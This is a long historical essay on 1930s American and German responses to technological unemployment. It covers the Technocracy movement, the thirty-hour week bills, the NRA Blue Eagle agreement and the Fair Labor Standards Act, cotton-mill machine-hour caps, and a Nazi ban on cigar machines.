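The course uses an allowance of 100,000 kilogram calories a day as an example and estimates that a Ford car travels about 15 miles on a gallon of petrol. A gallon contains roughly 31,000 kilogram calories, so the fuel for a drive of about 48 miles would use up the day's allowance and leave nothing for food.

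These rules would deal with one weakness of a money economy, where workers lose their jobs when other people hoard their income. Under the technocrats' plan, nobody's income would depend on sales. If the board budgeted for energy equal to four billion tons of coal and people used only three billion, it would leave the other billion in the ground and everyone would receive the next allowance as usual.

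The plan had no good way to decide what to produce or who should get scarce goods. Suppose a theatre has 500 seats for a play that 2,000 people want to see. Every seat takes the same energy to provide, so the price can't rise, and the theatre has to fill them by queue or lottery. The central office would know that the play had sold out, but not how much anyone would give up to see it. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* asks how the planners would have measured energy in service businesses, and whether they would only have replaced one price system with another. The VQR reviewer also doubted that energy was a fixed measure, as Scott claimed, since a unit of energy produces more goods whenever engineers improve the process.

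The planners expected to avoid most of these problems through abundance. They would set the equal allowance higher than most adults would find it convenient to spend, so that few people would have to choose between purchases. If output fell short of that, rationing would return, and the planners would have to decide how to allocate scarce goods without the prices that usually guide such decisions.

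### The sixteen-hour week

The next lesson, on the website of the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project*, describes the working year. Everyone would work from the age of 25 to 45, in four-hour shifts, for four days followed by three days off. The technocrats calculated that 660 hours a year from each worker would be enough:

- 660 hours in four-hour shifts is 165 working days.
- At four working days in every seven, that takes about 41 rounds, or 287 days.
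- The remaining 78 days of the year are holiday.

Seven groups of workers would start their four days at different times, so that four-sevenths of them were at work on any date. Six shifts a day would keep the factories running around the clock. Kellogg's had done something similar with four shifts, but the technocrats planned it for the whole continent. They cared most about the *load factor*, the amount a machine produces as a share of what it could produce running at full capacity all the time. They put the load factor of private cars at about 5 per cent. They also wanted goods to last. If a razor blade gave three years of shaves instead of three days, each factory could supply 365 times as many shaves, so the country could close more than 99 per cent of its razor blade factories.

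Making goods last longer and running machines for more hours saves equipment, but night shifts still need workers, so these measures don't explain how people could work so little. About 36 million Americans were aged 25 to 44 in 1930. If all of them had worked 660 hours a year, they would have supplied about 24 billion hours. In 1929 about 47 million people had jobs, and at 48 hours a week for fifty weeks they would have worked about 113 billion hours. Output per hour would have had to be nearly five times as high to match 1929's output. The cover of *The Technocrats Magazine* (1933) advertised $20,000 a year for every family, many times what a typical family earned, as the alternative to thirty million unemployed.

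Cutting out wasteful products, duplicated shops and financial work would have saved some labour, but it could not plausibly have saved four-fifths of it while raising incomes. The technocrats assumed that every producer could match the best plants, whose productivity they may have overestimated.

### Who would be in charge

The technocrats modelled their proposed government on the Bell Telephone system, which had more than 300,000 employees and appointed its engineers instead of electing them. They admired the company, which was then replacing its operators with dial telephones, for installing new equipment and reorganising its staff to suit.

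Every industry and service would belong to one of 50 to 100 organisations, each led by a director. The directors and a few others, about 100 people in all, would form the board that set the energy budget. They would appoint new directors from candidates put forward by senior staff and choose one of themselves to lead the continent until retirement. Two-thirds of them could overrule or remove him, but the public could not. The plan replaced states and countries with numbered map squares (New York City was in 7340) and juries with "impersonal and scientific" investigators.

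The argument for this was that technical questions have correct answers. Engineers can test which of two circuits works better, so nobody needs to vote on it. That is a good argument for letting engineers design circuits, but it doesn't apply to the first two steps of the energy plan, in which the board decides how much fuel to leave for later generations and how much to take from consumers for hospitals. Engineers can say what people would give up under each choice, but people who know all the facts may still disagree about which is better.

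The Study Course used a ferry to illustrate how design shapes behaviour without laws. Thousands of people crossed the Hudson River every day at 125th Street in New York and almost nobody crossed at 116th Street, because the ferry was at 125th. Johnston (2017), in *Technological parables and iconic illustrations*, traces the technocrats' part in spreading this way of thinking, later called the "technological fix". The example also shows how much power a planner has, since someone had chosen where to put the ferry, and the technocrats gave people who lived near 116th Street no way to object.

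Scott denied in 1933 that the word technocracy implied dictatorship by technicians. A year later the Study Course dismissed ideas of human equality and democracy as useless for designing the new system. In a 1938 speech that Jones quotes, Scott said that if any minority stood in the way, "youth will concede nothing short of that minority's annihilation".

### The collapse of January 1933

By the end of 1932, magazines were rushing to publish articles on technocracy and publishers were competing to sell short books about it. American Heritage suggests that technocracy clubs may have had a quarter of a million members at their peak in early 1933. In an oral history held by Columbia University, Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary, recalled the technocrats' plan for a working day of about four hours, and linked the technocrats with the bill for a thirty-hour week that came before Congress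 that winter.

Meanwhile, the New York Herald Tribune had looked into Scott's past. His former colleagues in the Technical Alliance had wrongly believed that he held a doctorate from the technical university at Charlottenburg, in Berlin. Time reported that he had worked with a cement-pouring gang at a wartime construction project in Alabama in 1918 and later supplied floor polish to customers in New York. Professors at Ohio State University withdrew as sponsors of his lecture there. Scott's lack of a degree mattered because he had kept most of his data private and was asking the public to trust him as an expert, although it did not make his calculations wrong.

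On 13 January 1933 Scott spoke on national radio from the Hotel Pierre in New York, before 400 bankers, industrialists, artists and economists. The speech was vague, and he refused to answer questions. According to Time's *Technocracy's Week*, he had said earlier that evening, "We do not have to answer our critics." The American Engineering Council called the movement the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated". Time noted that Columbia's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, had praised the technocrats' data in his annual report just weeks before, but he and Rautenstrauch then cut the university's ties with Scott.

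The Committee on Technocracy split the same month. The writer Harold Loeb led one faction, the Continental Committee on Technocracy, while Scott and Hubbert founded Technocracy Incorporated. The two groups tried to reunite at a convention in Chicago later that year. According to Jones, someone asked what would happen if factory owners refused to cooperate, Scott recommended a bayonet, and the meeting broke up. The Continental Committee lasted until 1936.

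Temple thought the New Deal had stolen the technocrats' audience. The New Deal may help to explain why they never won that audience back, but the speech and the split came before Roosevelt took office in March 1933. The standard history, *Technocracy and the American dream* (Akin, 1977), blames the technocrats' failure to reconcile rule by experts with democracy. They also had no plan for getting into power. They expected the price system to collapse, and an economist later asked Scott why, if it did, anyone would choose technocracy next (*History and Purpose of Technocracy*).

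### Grey suits and a Canadian ban

Some of the movement's ideas spread through other groups, such as the Utopian Society of America, founded in Los Angeles in 1933. The society used secret rituals to teach similar ideas about abundance and planned production, and claimed hundreds of thousands of members in 1934 before it faded.

Technocracy Incorporated became a disciplined organisation with its own emblem. Its members wore grey suits, drove grey cars and saluted Scott in public. In 1942 it spent $100,000 on newspaper advertisements, which led Temple to suspect wealthy backers and a new fascist movement. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, a friend of Scott's, asked him about the campaign and concluded that the members had pooled their savings to pay for it.

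Members of Technocracy Incorporated first expected the price system to collapse by 1937, and then by 1940. Canada banned the organisation in 1940 because it opposed the war, and that October the police arrested several of its members. By the time the government lifted the ban in 1943, the organisation supported the war and wanted to conscript the whole country, including industry and wealth. After the war, it held tours and motorcades on the Pacific coast, but membership declined steadily from 1948.

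## The thirty-hour bill, the Blue Eagle agreement and the forty-hour week

Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced a bill for a compulsory thirty-hour week in December 1932, when newspapers were covering the technocrats heavily. Hoover and Teagle had asked employers to share work, but Black, a Democrat, wanted Congress to require it. His bill never became law, but it pushed Roosevelt's administration to set its own limits on hours, first through a pledge that employers signed in the summer of 1933 and later through the law that established the forty-hour week.

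Three weeks after Roosevelt won the November 1932 election, William Green, the president of the American Federation of Labor, called for a six-hour day and a five-day week. Neumann and colleagues recount that Black's bill followed three weeks later. According to *Thirty-Hour Week*, an encyclopedia entry, the Federation drafted the bill and Black hoped it would create six million jobs. At an earlier House hearing, printed in *Unemployment in the United States*, Green said that labour accepted mechanical devices but wanted a share of the benefits, and shorter hours were one way to get it.

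### A ban on goods made in long weeks

The Supreme Court then read the constitution as allowing Congress to regulate trade between the states but not factory hours, so Black relied on the power over trade. According to *Black Thirty-Hour Bill*, his bill would have banned shipping goods to another state or abroad from any establishment where people worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. This was legally risky. In 1918 the Court had struck down a federal child labour law by one vote, as the Labor Department's historian Grossman recounts in *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, and that law had also banned shipments between states.

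A thirty-hour week was attractive because it seemed to offer enough work for everyone. In 1933 about 38.6 million Americans had jobs and 12.8 million did not. If everyone with a job had been working 40 hours and had dropped to 30, the same total hours would have employed about 51.5 million people, almost exactly the whole labour force. But a ban on shipping goods would not have covered shops, offices, hotels or private households, and many factories had already cut their hours. In June 1932 factories employed 5.1 million people for an average of 32.8 hours. At 30 hours each, the same work would have employed about 5.6 million, a gain of half a million. The real gain might have been larger, because the average combined plants on very short weeks with plants still on 48 hours or more, but it could not have come near six million unless business revived.

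The bill set no minimum wage or any other rule about pay. Black argued that the shorter week would spread purchasing power and reduce the need for public relief, but as with Share-the-Work, most of the money would have come from the pay of people who already had jobs. The Harvard Crimson's *Labor's Black Death* predicted that smaller incomes would make business stagnate further. Not every employer objected. Time reported that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, shocked many businessmen by telling a committee of Congress that he favoured something close to thirty hours.

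### Dahlberg's case for making labour scarce

Arthur Dahlberg, an economist and engineer, made the most developed economic argument for the bill. He said he had written most of his recent book, *Jobs, Machines, and Capitalism*, before the slump. Angry Bear's *What is the Most Useful Idea in Economics?* (2020) reprints the testimony he gave to a Senate subcommittee on 18 January 1933.

Dahlberg disagreed that machines led directly to unemployment. Unemployment had stayed fairly steady in the 1920s, when employers were installing machines very fast. He argued that machines had instead changed the kind of work people did. They had pushed workers out of industries whose products people wanted without prompting, and into jobs such as advertising, selling life insurance and serving hot dogs, where someone first had to create the demand. Workers in those jobs had little bargaining power, so wages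 fell behind and employers kept most of the gain from the machines.

Dahlberg argued that wealthy households already had most of what they wanted, so they invested the extra income in new plants and about $10 billion of foreign loans and shares. The economy kept running as long as they went on investing. When they stopped, firms paid out less in wages, sales fell, and the slump began.

Dahlberg wanted to shorten the working week until employers had to compete for workers, which would raise wages and give industry a market. His evidence was the First World War, when the war effort took about a third of the labour that had gone into ordinary industry. Between 1914–15 and 1918–19 the share of national income going to the richest 5 per cent fell from 33 per cent to about 25. Manufacturers also simplified their products, with tyre makers, for example, cutting their range from 287 varieties to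 32. Dahlberg claimed that industry's average output was 12 per cent higher than before the war, with two-thirds of the labour.

The war is weak evidence for a shorter week because the government was also borrowing and buying enough to produce full employment whatever hours people worked. Dahlberg mentioned war orders only as strengthening the effect. With one worker in four unemployed, a shorter week would have had to create millions of jobs before employers needed to compete for workers. His argument linking machines to aggregate demand is stronger. If the gains from a machine go to people who may not spend them, the compensation described by Say and Douglas can fail, and Dahlberg gave a reason why it might fail only after several prosperous years.

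### How the recovery act displaced the bill

The Senate passed Black's bill by 53 votes to 30 on 6 April 1933, a month after Roosevelt took office. Eleven days later it refused to reconsider the vote, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Five-Day Week Bill* (1933).

Roosevelt favoured limits on working hours, but not the thirty-hour bill. Frances Perkins, his labour secretary, described the administration's objections some twenty years later in the oral history held by Columbia University. The bill limited every worker in every industry to thirty hours a week and provided no way of setting a just wage. Some industries have to run continuously, and others depend on nature. Perkins told one audience that nobody had yet invented a "six hour cow". Cows have to be milked when they come in from pasture, and most dairies were in remote places with few unemployed people to fill a second shift.

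According to the Columbia University interviews, Perkins also warned Roosevelt about pay. She predicted that employers would exploit the least advantaged workers, and that building workers, who had spent years pushing up their rates, would not accept thirty hours' wages. Roosevelt agreed and told her to try to talk Black out of the bill. She went to see him three times but could not persuade him. When she asked a union leader why he supported the bill, he replied that it was "the only thing". She concluded that the union leaders had not thought the matter through. She was not neutral, because she had her own wage and hours bill in reserve.

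Perkins took her objections to the House Labor Committee, where she proposed a minimum wage, exceptions to the thirty-hour limit and federal control of production. Papers Past's *Production Control* explains that a factory in a large town could have run day and night with four six-hour shifts, as Kellogg's did, while a rival with fewer workers nearby had to cut its output. The later industry codes dealt with this problem by limiting machine-hours.

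Green opposed a legal minimum wage for men because he thought employers would treat the minimum as the maximum. He asked instead for a guarantee that workers could join unions and bargain through representatives of their choice. Meanwhile, two groups of officials were drafting a broader recovery bill, which would suspend the antitrust laws for industries that agreed on minimum wages and maximum hours. When Perkins showed Green the draft, he said employers could use it to put the unions out of business. General Hugh Johnson, one of its drafters, then added a guarantee of collective bargaining as section 7(a). Leon Keyserling, who also took part, later attributed the labour provisions to "haphazard accidents" and the wish to get rid of Black's bill.

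*The Black bill, Green and the Blue Eagle* (2015), an online essay that collects these recollections, is partly right to conclude that the unions won the right to bargain by giving up the thirty-hour week. The threat of Black's bill gave Green his influence over the draft, but the unions did not give up the thirty-hour week, and their supporters in Congress brought it back in 1934 and 1935. Perkins said in the Columbia University interviews that Black stopped pressing his bill because the new codes would limit hours industry by industry.

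Roosevelt signed the National Industrial Recovery Act on 16 June 1933. Each industry was to write a code of fair competition, which the National Recovery Administration (NRA) had to approve. The general target was a 35-hour week, but industries were slow to write the codes. Production rebounded sharply between March and July, and the average factory week rose to 42.9 hours. Employers were meeting much of the new demand with longer weeks, which Teagle's committee had tried to prevent.

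### The Blue Eagle

To get quicker results, Roosevelt asked employers in July 1933 to sign the President's Reemployment Agreement (PRA). Those who signed promised to limit the week to 35 hours for factory workers and 40 for others, and to pay at least 40 cents an hour in factories. They also promised to raise the pay of workers who earned more than the minimum and, with some exceptions, not to employ children under 16. In return they could display the NRA's emblem, a blue eagle above the words "We do our part".

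The minimum wage protected the lowest-paid workers better than Black's bill would have. Someone paid 30 cents an hour for 48 hours earned $14.40 a week, and would earn $14 at 40 cents an hour for 35 hours. But someone paid 50 cents an hour for 48 hours earned $24 a week, and would have needed about 69 cents an hour to earn the same in 35 hours.

The government relied on customers to enforce the agreement. Post offices displayed lists of the firms that had signed, and Roosevelt praised them on the radio. In late August the NRA sent 1.5 million volunteers door to door to collect 20 million promises to support firms with the emblem. Shops without the emblem risked losing customers. Within a couple of months nearly nine in ten establishments had signed, according to the American Economic Association's *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024). Grossman puts the total at more than 2.3 million agreements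 covering 16.3 million employees, or about two-fifths of everyone with a job.

Many industries negotiated their own limits, and often got more than 35 hours. Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions*, list the limits that applied in 1933 under the agreement or an early code:

| Industry | Weekly limit |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 35 hours on average, 48 in peak periods |
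| Cotton textiles | 40 hours |
| Iron and steel | 40 hours averaged over six months, 48 in any one week |
| Ice cream | 48 hours from May to September, 40 otherwise |
| Beet sugar | 40 hours, 56 in the beet season |

These exceptions addressed Perkins's complaint about rigidity, since a sugar factory could work long weeks when the beets arrived. They also made 40 hours a more common limit than 35.

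### How many jobs the agreement created

Holding hourly pay and other factors constant, Taylor (2011), in *Work-sharing During the Great Depression*, estimates that shorter weeks created nearly 2.5 million jobs in about four months. But the agreement also made employers pay more per hour, which discouraged hiring and offset close to half of the gain, leaving about 1.3 million jobs, roughly a tenth of the number unemployed in 1933. Most of those jobs disappeared once the industry codes replaced the agreement. The codes let firms act as cartels, and a cartel that raises prices sells less and needs fewer workers.

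*Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions* (2024), by Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth, uses the forms that individual factories filled in for the 1933 and 1935 censuses of manufactures. In eight industries the forms recorded the number of workers and the total hours for each month, so dividing hours by workers gives the average week. Three-quarters of the plants made ice or ice cream, but these were tiny, and most of the workers were in cotton, steel and cars.

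Their method relies on *bunching*, the clustering of many firms at the same point because of a rule. After the agreement took effect, many plants' hours clustered around the limit. In steel, the share of plants within two hours of the limit more than doubled between July and September 1933. No similar shift occurred in the same months of 1935, when there was no major change in the rules on hours, so the season does not explain it.

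To see how bunching reveals new jobs, suppose that plants on a 50-hour week employ 1,000 people when a 40-hour limit comes into force. The plants cut their hours, so the 50-hour group loses 1,000 jobs. If the 40-hour group gains 1,000, the plants have shortened the week without hiring anyone. If it gains 1,250, they have hired enough people to replace all the lost hours. Fishback and colleagues made this comparison for each band of hours, subtracting the jobs lost above the limit from the jobs gained just below it. By this measure, employment in August 1933 was about 24 per cent higher than in July. The gain lasted through October and then gradually shrank.

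The figure of 24 per cent is an upper bound because the calculation covers only plants near or above the limit. A plant already on a 25-hour week did not have to change anything, but it now had to compete for workers with plants that were hiring and paying more per hour. It may have hired fewer people as a result, and the calculation leaves out those losses. In Fishback and colleagues' theoretical model, the limit raises the pay and conditions that every firm has to offer and reduces total output. The best policy in the model is a hiring subsidy, which would raise employment without limiting hours.

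Their monthly figures for 115 industries suggest a smaller gain. In the months before compliance weakened in the spring of 1934, employment under the agreement was about 11 per cent higher and the average week about 8 per cent shorter, after allowing for industrial production. Total hours rose by only 2 or 3 per cent, which could be due to chance. The agreement therefore seems to have divided roughly the same work among more people. These estimates are also limited because nearly all industries came under the rules at about the same time, leaving few for comparison.

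Both studies find that the agreement created jobs quickly and that the gain later shrank, but Fishback and colleagues find a milder decline than Taylor. In their 115 industries, the gain for those under codes was still about 11 per cent until the spring of 1934 and about 6 per cent afterwards. The results differ partly because Taylor works with monthly changes and holds hourly pay constant, whereas Fishback and colleagues let pay vary to measure the effect of the whole package. They also report that Taylor's estimate for the recovery act goes from slightly positive to slightly negative as he adds more controls, while theirs change less.

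### What happened to pay

Workers in industries with long weeks got the largest rises in hourly pay, which grew 9.4 per cent faster there than elsewhere, but their weekly pay grew less than other workers'. An industry that went from 45 hours to 35 needed a 29 per cent rise in hourly pay to keep weekly earnings the same, and employers raised it by much less. On the estimates in the appendix, hourly pay grew about 5 per cent more in an industry that had worked 45 hours than in one that had worked 35, but weekly pay grew about 8 per cent less.

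This is a comparison between industries, and wages were rising generally in the autumn of 1933, so many people in the long-hours industries did not take home fewer dollars. But they gave up part of the rise that others got, which in effect paid for some of the new jobs. Employers also paid, because labour cost them about 11 per cent more per hour. The 1933 agreement therefore divided the cost between workers and employers, whereas Share-the-Work had put nearly all of it on workers.

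Shorter hours outlasted the agreement. Within months, many companies were ignoring the 35-hour rule, but they did not go back to their old schedules. Before the agreement, plenty of firms ran 50- or 60-hour weeks. Chris Vickers told the American Economic Association that this "just goes away in a month". Most firms settled at about 40 hours.

### The thirty-hour bill returns

With millions still unemployed, supporters of the thirty-hour week tried again. In March 1934 the House Labor Committee unanimously backed a bill that would have forbidden wage cuts and allowed emergency exemptions, as Papers Past's *Thirty-Hour Week* reported. Black introduced a new version in the Senate in 1935. After hearings in January and February, the majority of the Senate Judiciary Committee sent it to the full Senate with a six-page report, *Thirty-hour work week* (1935), submitted by Matthew Neely of West Virginia.

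The new bill was tougher than the first. It would have written a thirty-hour limit into every industry code and barred federal agencies from buying from or lending to firms that broke it. Offenders would have faced a fine of at least $200, up to three months in prison, or both. The bill's protection of pay was weak, because employers could still cut daily or weekly wages after giving workers a chance to discuss the cut through representatives of their choice.

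Warren Austin, a Vermont Republican, wrote the minority's case against the bill in *Thirty-Hour Work Week* (Austin, 1935). He objected that a railway could break the law by carrying goods without knowing how many hours their makers had worked, and he argued that Congress had no power over manufacturing. Most of the report is testimony from economists and employers.

M. H. Reymond, an industrial engineer, objected that the bill would either place "the entire burden of unemployment relief" on workers who had jobs or raise hourly pay so much that firms would close or put off expanding. Walter Mitchell, who represented furniture makers, said hourly pay would have to rise by a third to keep weekly pay the same, since most codes had a 40-hour week.

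The witnesses disagreed about how much this would raise prices. A union leader had estimated a rise of only 3 to 3.5 per cent. Robert Wood, the president of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, replied that this estimate counted the extra labour cost at only one stage of production. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a shirt factory's own wages are a tenth of the price of a shirt, raising them by a third adds about 3 per cent to the price. If wages in cotton mills, dye works, railways and shops bring the total to half of the price, and all of them rise by a third, the shirt costs about 17 per cent more. The bill did not cover all of those stages, so its effect on prices would have fallen between these two cases.

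The economist Neil Carothers argued more crudely that halving the normal 44-hour week would destroy the American standard of living, and that people would starve if Congress kept halving it. He concluded that a cut to thirty hours would do some of the same harm. His argument holds when everyone who wants a job has one, but in 1935 millions of people were out of work and could have worked the hours that others gave up.

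The committee also heard from Victor Clark of the Library of Congress, who doubted that machines were the cause of the trouble. He said nobody knew whether machines had made poverty and idleness better or worse, and like Dankert he expected human wants to keep growing. Wood was more sympathetic to the aim of a shorter working week. He said the week had already fallen from 59 hours to 40 and his children might see it reach 30, but Congress was going too fast.

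The Senate never passed the 1935 bill. On 12 August it voted 61 to 23 against replacing another labour standards bill with the thirty-hour week, according to Voteview's roll-call record. Senators may have objected to the substitution as much as to the thirty-hour week itself, but the vote was a large change from 1933. Unemployment had fallen since then, and most factories were already working about 40 hours a week or less.

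### Forty hours, with overtime

The codes had ended by then. On 27 May 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in a case about a Brooklyn poultry firm, that the recovery act had handed too much of the government's power to private interests. Most industries kept their shorter weeks, but according to Grossman, about 40 per cent of government contractors, with 1.5 million workers, cut wages below the code standards and lengthened hours beyond them. Congress responded in 1936 with a law requiring most contractors to adopt a 40-hour week.

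A general law had to wait until March 1937, when the Court changed its position and upheld a state minimum wage. Roosevelt asked Perkins what had happened to "that nice unconstitutional bill" she had put away. Black, who had wanted a thirty-hour week, agreed to sponsor the new bill with a forty-hour limit. Its supporters still said that shorter hours would create jobs for the unskilled, but they relied more on the need to end sweatshops and child labour. Isador Lubin, whose 1928 survey had shown how long dismissed workers took to find new jobs, testified that in a depression, firms that overworked their staff could force better employers to do the same.

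The unions were divided. Green and John L. Lewis, who led the rival federation, wanted the law to cover only low-paid workers without a union, while the clothing unions wanted something stronger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fair Labor Standards Act* (2000) describes how some union leaders fought the bill outright. Southern congressmen objected to the minimum wage. Members of Congress proposed 72 amendments, nearly all of which weakened the bill, and the version Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938 applied to industries with only about a fifth of the labour force. The Fair Labor Standards Act set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and limited the normal week to 44 hours, then to 40 from October 1940.

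Employers could still ask for weeks longer than the limit but had to pay time and a half for the extra hours. Ralph Flanders, a machine-tool manufacturer who opposed Black's 1935 bill, had recommended overtime pay beyond 40 hours instead.

Suppose again that a factory needs 4,800 hours of work a week and pays 50 cents an hour. With 100 workers on 48 hours each, it pays $2,000 for the first 40 hours and $600 for the last eight at time and a half, or $2,600 in total. With 120 workers on 40 hours each, it pays $2,400. Hiring the 20 extra workers saves $200 a week in wages, so it is worthwhile if each adds less than $10 a week in training, supervision and other expenses that do not depend on hours. If they add more, the factory keeps the 48-hour week and its workers get the overtime premium.

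An employer can also avoid the extra cost by setting a lower basic rate for new jobs. At about 46 cents an hour, a 48-hour week with overtime pays $24, the same as 50 cents an hour without overtime pay. The minimum wage prevents this only for the lowest-paid workers. Overtime pay may therefore create fewer jobs than the first calculation suggests, and few firms were working long weeks when the law began. Goff (2022) points out that the effect of overtime pay has been hard to measure because the rule applies across the country and has changed little over time. There is no estimate for 1938 comparable to those for the Blue Eagle.

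The law lasted partly because it required little change from most employers. Between the Blue Eagle agreement and the end of the 1930s the factory week averaged less than 41 hours, so the law confirmed a practice the agreement had already spread. The overtime rule also dealt with the difficulty Perkins had seen in Black's bill, because a firm with a seasonal rush or a shortage of workers could pay for longer hours without asking for an exemption. The law also had no end date, whereas the Blue Eagle had depended on an emergency and on customers who cared about it.

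The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1941 and overturned the child labour decision of 1918. Black, whom Roosevelt had appointed to the Court in 1937, joined the unanimous ruling. By 1943 the country was short of workers, and Roosevelt ordered a 48-hour week in the areas and industries that needed labour most. Employers there paid time and a half for the last eight hours, and Congress did not have to repeal the forty-hour week.

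## Limits and bans on machines in the United States and Germany

Limits on working hours left employers free to buy any machine, and higher hourly pay sometimes gave them a reason to. A few people wanted to restrict machines instead. Some suggested a pause in research, several American industries limited how long factories could run their equipment, and a Nazi law restricted machines in German cigar factories for 25 years.

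### Calls for a scientific holiday

In September 1927 Edward Burroughs, the Bishop of Ripon, preached in Leeds to members of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which was meeting there. He suggested that people outside science might be no less happy if every physics and chemistry laboratory closed for ten years and the researchers worked on helping people live together. British and American newspapers discussed the idea as a "scientific holiday".

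The bishop worried that knowledge had grown faster than wisdom, and unemployment was a minor part of his case. After 1929 the same complaint became largely about jobs. In 1932 the engineer Sir Alfred Ewing, then president of the Association, told its members that machines were taking away people's work and their pleasure in doing it well. He offered no remedy and did not ask anyone to stop inventing.

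American physicists campaigned against the idea of a holiday. In February 1934 Karl Compton and Robert Millikan, a Nobel prizewinner, spoke at a New York symposium on the theme that science creates jobs. Compton argued there, and later in his essay on the "bogey" of technological unemployment, that a pause would deprive the country of the jobs that future discoveries would bring. The physicists had their own interest in the matter, since the government had recently cut its research budgets sharply. Ricardo's objection also applied, because a country that stopped inventing could not make its competitors stop too.

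A research pause would also have taken effect too late. Given the average time that Ogburn's researchers later found between an invention and its practical use, closing the laboratories from 1927 to 1937 would mostly have held back products of the 1950s and 1960s. Employers were already installing electric motors, tractors and dial telephones, so protecting jobs in 1930 required restricting the use of existing machines.

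Congress limited machines on a small scale in the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933. The act required contractors on federally funded public works to use human labour instead of machinery wherever practicable and economical, and it generally limited their workers to 30 hours a week. This responded to the kind of anger that Bix describes in the town where a road contractor needed only eight men. The rule makes some sense on a relief project, because the government is buying jobs as well as a road. But the same money then builds less road, and a contractor with a steam shovel could easily argue that human labour was not "practicable" or "economical".

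### Eighty hours a week for a cotton mill

The most important American limit on machines came from mill owners. Cotton mills could make far more cloth than they could sell, and many southern mills ran their machines day and night. Massachusetts mills could not easily do the same because state law barred women from textile work in the evening and at night. The Cotton-Textile Institute, a trade association formed in 1926, tried to get its members to shorten their shifts and then to stop employing women and children at night. Most agreed, but a minority kept running at night and undercut the others. Each mill gained from breaking the agreement as long as its rivals kept it, so the Institute wanted a limit with the force of law.

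Roosevelt approved the cotton textile code, the first under the National Industrial Recovery Act, on 9 July 1933. It limited most workers to 40 hours a week, set minimum pay of $12 a week in the South and $13 in the North, and banned child labour under 16. It also included a *machine-hour limit*, which barred mills from running their spindles or looms for more than two 40-hour shifts, or 80 hours, a week.

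The 40-hour limit on workers created jobs, because a mill that had run two 55-hour shifts needed more people to run the same hours. The 80-hour limit on machines could have the opposite effect, since it stopped a busy mill from hiring a third shift. The machine limit's effect on total employment depended on which mills got the work instead.

Suppose two mills have 1,000 looms each, and customers order enough cloth to require 160,000 loom-hours a week. One worker tends 20 looms in the modern mill and 10 in the old mill. Everyone works 40 hours a week. Without a cap, the modern mill can sell more cheaply, so it runs three shifts and leaves the old mill enough orders for only one shift.

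| Cap on machines | Modern mill | Old mill | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 hours, 150 jobs | 40 hours, 100 jobs | 250 |
| 80 hours | 80 hours, 100 jobs | 80 hours, 200 jobs | 300 |

The cap adds 50 jobs only because it moves work to the mill that needs twice as much labour to make the same cloth. Buyers pay for the extra labour through higher prices, or owners do through lower profits. If the two mills had identical looms, the cap would move jobs from one town to the other without creating any. That could still matter a good deal to the people there, since many mill villages had no other employer.

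The example assumes that customers buy the same amount of cloth at the higher price. In practice the industry also used the cap to reduce output. Mills had produced heavily in the summer of 1933, before the code raised their costs, and by the end of the year they had too much unsold cloth. In December the NRA let the industry cut machine time by a quarter, to 60 hours a week. It approved another one-quarter cut for twelve weeks from June 1934. Other orders applied only to branches where stocks had built up. The code authority that asked for the cuts was made up largely of mill owners and was close to the Institute.

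When a mill cut its two shifts from 40 hours to 30, a southern worker on the minimum of 30 cents an hour took home $9 instead of $12. The rule reduced the supply of cloth by cutting workers' hours and pay. The United Textile Workers threatened to strike over the June order, and in September about 400,000 textile workers walked out. They also objected to the "stretch-out", in which managers gave each worker more looms to tend. The code's cap did little to prevent this because it limited only the hours each loom ran. The strike collapsed after three weeks, and many mills refused to take the strikers back.

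Mill owners had a reasonable argument for controlling output. When cloth sold for less than it cost to make, mills competed by cutting wages, and a minimum wage was hard to enforce in a bankrupt industry. But the cap on machines protected prices and weak firms whether or not it protected jobs. Fishback and colleagues' estimates of the jobs created by shorter weeks include cotton mills, but they do not separate out the cap's effect.

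### Who could install new equipment

The cotton code also required mills to get permission before they added spindles or looms. Owners could still replace old machines with the same number of new ones, even if the new ones needed fewer workers. The rule therefore kept newcomers and expanding rivals from adding to the industry's capacity, but it did not prevent machines from displacing workers.

Other industries wrote similar rules. The silk and hosiery codes limited machine-hours, the steel code barred new blast furnaces and open-hearth capacity, and the ice code restricted new plants. An earlier Oklahoma law had required anyone who wanted to sell ice to show that the public needed another supplier, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1932. The ice code could protect existing plants from new ones, but not from the electric refrigerators that were taking their customers.

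All these limits lost their legal force when the Supreme Court struck down the recovery act in May 1935. The Cotton-Textile Institute asked its members to keep to the old standards. As before the code, some did not, and third shifts spread in the following years. The 40-hour week for workers outlasted the codes, but limits on machine-hours had much less support. A mill with orders to fill had good reason to run a third shift, and the people it hired for that shift also benefited.

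In the United States, the inventors of one machine tried to limit its use themselves. John and Mack Rust, brothers who had developed a mechanical cotton picker, showed it to a crowd in Mississippi in 1936. They were socialists and feared what it would do to sharecroppers. Instead of selling the machines, they planned to lease them to growers who accepted conditions on wages and working hours, and to spend most of the profits on helping displaced workers. They could not make the plan work, and their picker was not yet reliable enough to sell in large numbers. During the 1940s, bigger manufacturers sold pickers to anyone who could pay.

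### The German cigar law

Cigar making was one of the few large German trades that still relied on handwork. In 1929, the area between Offenburg and Emmendingen in Baden had 263 tobacco factories with around 13,000 workers, according to *Machine Shop*, a guide from the Oberrheinisches Tabakmuseum in Mahlberg. Sweden and the Netherlands were already exporting machines that could replace many of these workers.

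In July 1933, less than six months after Hitler became chancellor, the government issued a law restricting the use of machines in the cigar industry. Der Führer (1934), the Nazi Party's newspaper in Baden, reported the following April that the law had halted mechanisation. The only exception it mentioned was *Stumpen*, short cigars cut off at both ends, which were still made by machine.

Cigar making was an attractive trade for such a law because rolling cigars required many workers, and hundreds of the factories were in villages with little other work. According to the museum, the ban was meant to save jobs and was also useful propaganda. The ban cost the government almost nothing, because cigar firms and their customers paid for it.

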